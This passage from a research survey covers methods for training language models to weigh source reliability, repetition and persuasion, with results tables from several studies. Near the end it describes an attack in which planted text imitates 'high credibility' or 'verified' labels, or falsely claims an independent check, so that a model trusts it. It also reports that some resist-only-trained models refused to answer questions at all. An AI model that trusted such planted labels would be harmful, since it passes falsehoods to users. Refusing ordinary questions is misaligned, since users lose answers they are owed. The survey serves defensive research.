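| With ledger | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| With ledger and rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The original prompt already contained all the facts, so restating them near the question made the two larger models use information they had been neglecting. The ledger format added little. Adding the rule raised the effect by a further 39 and 47 percentage points. The researchers didn't test the rule without the ledger, so it isn't clear whether the rule would work alone.

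The 9B model never responded to the track records, but the rule raised its response to a second, independent observation from 36 to 58 points. In a separate experiment, adding each source's exact number of correct reports raised the effect of track records to 22 and 23 points in the two 27B models above, but left it at zero in Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model.

The gains also appeared in 120 scenarios with different arrangements of sources and in 80 written in more natural language, where the rule and ledger together produced effects of 61 to 64 points in the two larger models. But the researchers wrote all of these scenarios, and all the models were from the Qwen family. In a real product, software would have to find the track records before it could put them in a ledger.

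The rule also made Qwen3.5-27B respond less to the timing of events, by about 12 points compared with the ledger alone. In the same model, filler text by itself reduced the influence of report order from 42 to 16 points, so a developer who tests a new instruction without a filler control may attribute an effect to the instruction that any extra text would have had.

### Making a model consistent under repetition

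*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on new examples. Schuster and colleagues used it to stop repeated text from overriding a model's preferences between sources. Their method doesn't require knowing which source is right, because the original model provides the training targets.

They made two copies of Gemma-3-4B and froze one as the "teacher". The other, the "student", saw pairs of prompts that were identical except that one of the two conflicting tables appeared twice in the second prompt. The training minimized

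0.2 × (difference from the teacher without repetition) + 0.8 × (difference from the teacher when only the student sees the repetition)

The first part preserves the model's existing source preferences. The second trains the student to answer a prompt with a repeated table as the teacher would answer it without the repetition. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and is zero when they match. For example, if the teacher gives the government's answer a probability of 60% and repetition lowers the student's probability to 30%, the divergence is about 0.19.

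The training used newspapers and private individuals as sources, along with fictional entities such as people and buildings. The test used new entities, along with government bodies, social media users and tables with no stated source. The researchers also told the fine-tuned model to consider the credibility of the sources, so these results reflect both the training and the prompt.

| Conflict | Effect of repetition, before → after | Preference for the government without repetition, before → after |
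|---|---|---|
| Government against an unattributed table | 45.9 → 9.6 points | 29.6 → 21.5 points |
| Government against social media | 33.2 → 7.2 points | 3.4 → 9.1 points |

In the first row, the method removed 79.2% of the repetition effect and kept 72.5% of the original preference. The gains therefore carried over to new kinds of sources. However, the format was still two short tables and a forced choice, and the researchers tried the method on only this one small model.

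If the teacher trusts governments too much or too little, the student learns to do the same, so the method can make a model consistent without making it calibrated. It suits models that already weigh single reports well and make mistakes mainly when a report appears twice.

### Training on reliability labels

A developer can make a model weigh sources differently by labeling each document and training the model to use the labels. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) labeled retrieved passages as having high, medium or low credibility. They collected about 15,000 training examples and had GPT-3.5 explain each correct answer by referring to the labels. They then trained three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters to produce such explanations.

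One test used 480 news quiz questions. In each prompt, between half and three quarters of the articles were fake and had low source reliability, while the real ones came from reputable news sites. The table gives scores out of 1.

| Model | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.231 | 0.408 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.204 | 0.227 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.430 | 0.279 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.204 | 0.315 |
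| Mistral 7B after the training | – | 0.613 |

The labels alone helped some models and made Llama 2 70B considerably worse. With the same labels, training nearly doubled Mistral's score. This gain also suggests that the model learned to rely on highly rated text in general, because the training labels reflected how well a passage matched the question, while the test labels also reflected whether its source was reliable.

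However, somebody had already decided which articles to trust, and the model only had to follow the labels. Three levels also can't distinguish a source that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time, unless the developer finds out how often the sources at each level are right.

*CrEst* (2025) followed up this work by estimating credibility automatically. It treats agreement among the documents in a prompt as a sign that they are credible. This avoids manual labeling, but copies of the same false story also agree with one another, so software should first group the documents by origin.

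### Training a model both to resist and to accept

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models both to resist persuasion and to accept it. They had Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B debate trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn, the models wrote several alternative replies, such as one that accepted the other model's answer and one that kept its own, and the debate continued separately from each reply. A reply earned a point if its answer was correct, plus a point for every correct answer in the continuations that followed it.

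The researchers then paired replies to the same message and trained models to prefer the one with more points. Some pairs rewarded resisting a mistake, and others rewarded accepting a correction. Resistance pairs were more common, so the researchers discarded some to balance the two. They compared this balanced training with training on only one kind of example. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 70B on new trivia debates.

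| Training | Kept a right answer when challenged | Accepted a correction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

After resist-only training, the largest of the three models accepted almost no useful corrections. The training didn't help it keep its right answers either, partly because some of the trained versions refused to answer questions at all. The two smaller models did become more resistant, but their acceptance of corrections fell from about 60% or more to about 20%. Balanced training gave the best average in all three models, although Mistral's acceptance of corrections fell from 66% to 59%.

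A test with only false claims would have favored resist-only training, which is the wrong method. In one such test, an opponent argued repeatedly for false answers to questions from other datasets. The untrained 70B model adopted 61% of the false answers, the balanced model 23% and the resist-only model 15%.

The benefits partly carried over to another task. When the 70B model discussed commonsense questions with an untrained 8B model, the pair's accuracy differed by 5.3 percentage points depending on which model spoke first. Balanced training reduced this gap to 0.8 points but did not raise the pair's best accuracy, which stayed at 78.5%.

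Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined what determined whether a trained 8B model changed its answer. The probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the proposed one predicted its decision about 96% of the time, while how confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. The model had learned to compare how plausible the two answers seemed. This works well for trivia, because a model may recognize a right answer it couldn't recall. It would help much less with a museum's new closing time, because five o'clock and six o'clock are equally plausible, so the model has to judge the source.

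### Training on calculated probabilities

A model can learn to imitate a perfect reasoner if a developer can calculate what that reasoner would conclude. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this with flight recommendations in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. A simulated user chose among three flights in each of five rounds, and the model had to work out the user's preferences from those choices. A simple program did the same task by keeping a probability for each of 624 possible sets of preferences and updating the probabilities with Bayes' rule.

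The researchers fine-tuned three models in two ways. One version of each model learned from an assistant that was always right about which flight the user would choose. The other learned from the program's best guesses, which were often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows accuracy after the fifth round.

| Model | No training | Trained on right answers | Trained on the program's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
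| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The program itself reached 81%, and random guessing would get 33%. Training on the program's guesses, which were sometimes wrong, worked better than training on answers that were always right. In the first round nobody could know what the user wanted, so a right answer at that point was partly luck, which a model can't learn to reproduce. The program's guesses reflected the available evidence. With enough right answers, a model should eventually learn the same thing, but they are a noisier signal.

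The skill carried over to other tasks. After training on the program's guesses about flights, the models scored 59% to 66% on hotel recommendations, up from 36% to 41%, and 69% to 73% on shopping for real products, up from 43% to 59%. With 500 human users, the trained models improved from round to round, while the original ones didn't. But training improved overall accuracy for only some of the models, because the original models already did well with people, who have predictable tastes such as a preference for cheap flights.

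None of these tasks involved judging a source. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, applied a similar idea to reports that may be copies. In one of their examples, the prior probability that a valve is open is 65%. Ava, who has been correct in 8 of 10 measurements, checks the valve and reports that it is open. Cleo reads Ava's report and repeats it.

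The researchers estimate reliability by adding one correct and one incorrect measurement to the record, which keeps a short record from implying certainty. Ava's reliability is then 9/12, or 75%, so her report multiplies the odds by 3 and raises the probability to 85%. Cleo's report doesn't change the probability. If Ben, with 5 correct measurements and 1 incorrect, had instead checked the valve himself and found it open, the probability would have risen to 94%. A model that mistakes Cleo's report for a measurement as good as Ben's will also arrive at 94%, instead of the correct 85%.

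Each training case came in several versions, which differed in who had copied from whom. A baseline method trained the model on the correct probabilities for seven versions. The new method added three requirements:

- a copied or irrelevant report should leave the model's probability unchanged
- a new measurement should change the log odds by the correct amount, however many copies came before it
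- the order of the reports shouldn't matter

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini three times with each method. After eight successive copies of a report, the baseline models' log odds had drifted by 1.01 and 1.11 on average. A drift of 1.01 multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7. The models trained with the added requirements drifted by only 0.09 and 0.12. Their typical error in responding to new measurements was also lower, by 41% in Qwen and 44% in Phi.

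A model that ignored every report would also show no drift. To check for this, the researchers compared prompts in which the same person reported the same result, either as a copy or as a new measurement. The baseline models showed only 3% and 7% of the correct difference between the two, compared with 78% and 77% after the new training. The retrained models had therefore learned to discount copies without ignoring new evidence.

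However, none of the seven versions in the baseline training contained a copied report, so part of the improvement may come simply from seeing copies during training. A fairer baseline would also learn the correct probabilities for prompts with copied reports.

The next table shows how well Qwen3-4B coped with unfamiliar material, as its typical error in log odds when new measurements arrived.

| What was unfamiliar | Baseline training | With the added requirements |
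|---|---|---|
| Subjects and source names | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Longer chains of copies | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Other patterns of copying | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| Wording of the reports | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Priors and track records | 0.98 | 0.87 |

The models learned how to handle copies in general, but they didn't learn the formula for reliability. On unfamiliar priors and track records, the new method's probabilities were slightly less accurate than the baseline's. The training data may explain this, because every source in it had an estimated reliability between 56% and 83%, while those in the test ranged from 20% to 92%. Training included no sources whose answers were uninformative or whose "yes" was evidence for "no". Training data should include such sources if users are likely to encounter them.

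A further simulation fed each model's conclusions back to it, with more simulated people repeating them the more confident the model was. After three rounds, the new training had reduced drift and error by 65% to 77% in Qwen and by 79% to 91% in Phi. However, the prompts in this study always stated correctly where each report came from, and real people don't label their messages as copies.

### How training goes wrong

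Training on too many examples of resistance can teach a model blanket distrust. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had to discard some of these examples even though their debates weren't designed to favor resistance. A developer who collects failures from a live product will probably get an even more lopsided set, because users are more likely to notice when a model believes a hoax than when it wrongly rejects a correction. The remedy is to add true endorsements until each kind of source is right as often in the training data as it is in use.

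A model can also learn to judge claims by wording that happens to accompany false ones. In Pan and colleagues' news quiz, language models wrote the fake articles and news organizations published the real ones. That is acceptable for testing whether a model follows labels, but a model trained on such articles without labels could learn to distrust generated prose and believe any lie that a person had written well. To prevent this, a developer can write true and false claims in every style and assign names and titles at random, so that only a source's track record predicts whether it is right. Some phrasings should be kept out of training and used only in the test.

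*Labels that attackers can copy.* A model that has learned to trust passages marked "high credibility" may also trust a web page with those words in its first line. The model of Huang and colleagues has a similar weakness, since an attacker can falsely claim that he "ran a new check without seeing any other report". Software should keep its own labels in a part of the prompt where document text can't appear, and remove imitations from the documents. Including pages labeled "verified" by their own writers in the training data can also help. If such pages are true no more often than similar pages without the word, the best weight for "verified" is zero.

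A model can also learn to recognize a reliable source without using that knowledge in its answer. Zhang and colleagues' two 27B models already identified the better track record about 99% of the time with the original prompt, so training them further to identify reliable sources would have made almost no difference. The training has to score the final answer, for example on pairs of prompts that differ only in which source has the better record. A model that gives the same probability for both prompts loses points on at least one, however well it can describe the difference. Comparing the model's final probability with the one implied by its own estimates, as *BASIL* does, would show how much of the gap between them remains after training.
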